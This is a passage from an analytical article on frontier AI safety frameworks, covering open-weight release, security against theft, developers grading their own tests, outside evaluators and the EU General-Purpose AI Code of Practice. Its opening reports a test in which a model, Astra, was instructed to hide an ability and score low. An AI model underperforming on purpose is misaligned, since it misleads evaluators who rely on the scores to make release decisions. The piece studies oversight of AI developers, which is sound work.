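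Astra was instructed to do this, so the test doesn't show that it has ever hidden an ability on its own. But the result weakens any release decision that rests on a low score. A success, such as a working attack on a browser, is harder to dismiss.

### Why open weights remove later control

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this makes biological and cyber misuse of such models less worrying, because small cases would probably be noticed before large ones. That is less reassuring if the first serious case is a successful attack on a power grid, but being able to withdraw a model is clearly valuable.

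A developer that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model) gives up all of this control, as the uncensored models on Hugging Face show. Testing the refusals is therefore of little use for judging the long-term risk of an open-weight release. The developer needs to test the model with its safeguards removed and assume that someone will later improve its tools and give it more computing power.

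Theft has a similar effect, which is why the frameworks also cover security. DeepMind recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that reach its cyber threshold. It acknowledges that such models might interest state spies, but argues that stronger security would probably sacrifice too much innovation, given that defenders can use AI and adapt. DeepMind also allows for publishing the weights of a model above a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. That judgment could be right in some cases, but DeepMind could not reverse the release.

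### Who checks the developer

Developers set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that "Critical" is a level on OpenAI's own scale, "assessed by OpenAI". An analysis called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed most of the April changes, but criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

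The companies can reply that they know their models best and already use outside testers. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability, the non-profit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, and AISI examined whether its reasoning would be easy to monitor. Anthropic's policy has rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. These checks make it harder to hide a dangerous result, but they don't give the outsiders a veto. AISI also said limited time had restricted the depth of its Astra evaluation.

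Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" give a company further room for interpretation. The same commentary that questioned OpenAI's automation requirement called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. OpenAI says it is difficult to set indicative scores for its newest biology tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to do so.

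A precise number would be easier to enforce, as Amazon's 10-point rule shows, but it can become obsolete or miss the harm that matters. OpenAI has already retired the two cyber tests it used for the High level because its models' scores were nearing the maximum. A better compromise would be to set the tests and passing scores before each model is ready, publish them after the decision, and explain any departure from them. The company could still use its judgement, and outsiders could see where it had done so.

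A developer that classifies a model as High as a precaution gets the safeguards in place sooner, but may never establish whether the model really is High. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology in July 2025. Fourteen months later, it still described Astra's High biological rating as precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change it. Without a firm finding, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are unnecessary for honest users, or whether a later model has moved well beyond the level they were built for.

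Waiting for proof would usually be worse than acting without it, since a human trial can take longer than the time between model releases. The Astra cyber decision suggests that a company can act before it has proof and still reach a finding. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August and made its finding 25 days later.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has partly addressed the criticism that developers set their own rules. Developers can show that they comply with its binding AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence.

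The Code's definition of cyber offence covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can pose this risk by making such attacks possible for less skilled people or by increasing the damage that capable attackers can do. This definition is broader than OpenAI's Critical threshold because the model doesn't have to work alone.

Signatories must define levels of risk in advance, test the model, and decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean restricting, delaying or withdrawing the model. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining their decision and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test the model.

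The developer still sets the threshold but has to justify it to a regulator. Fraud is not one of the four named risks. Signatories must also look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale. A developer could decide that automated fraud is one of these, but the Code doesn't require it to.
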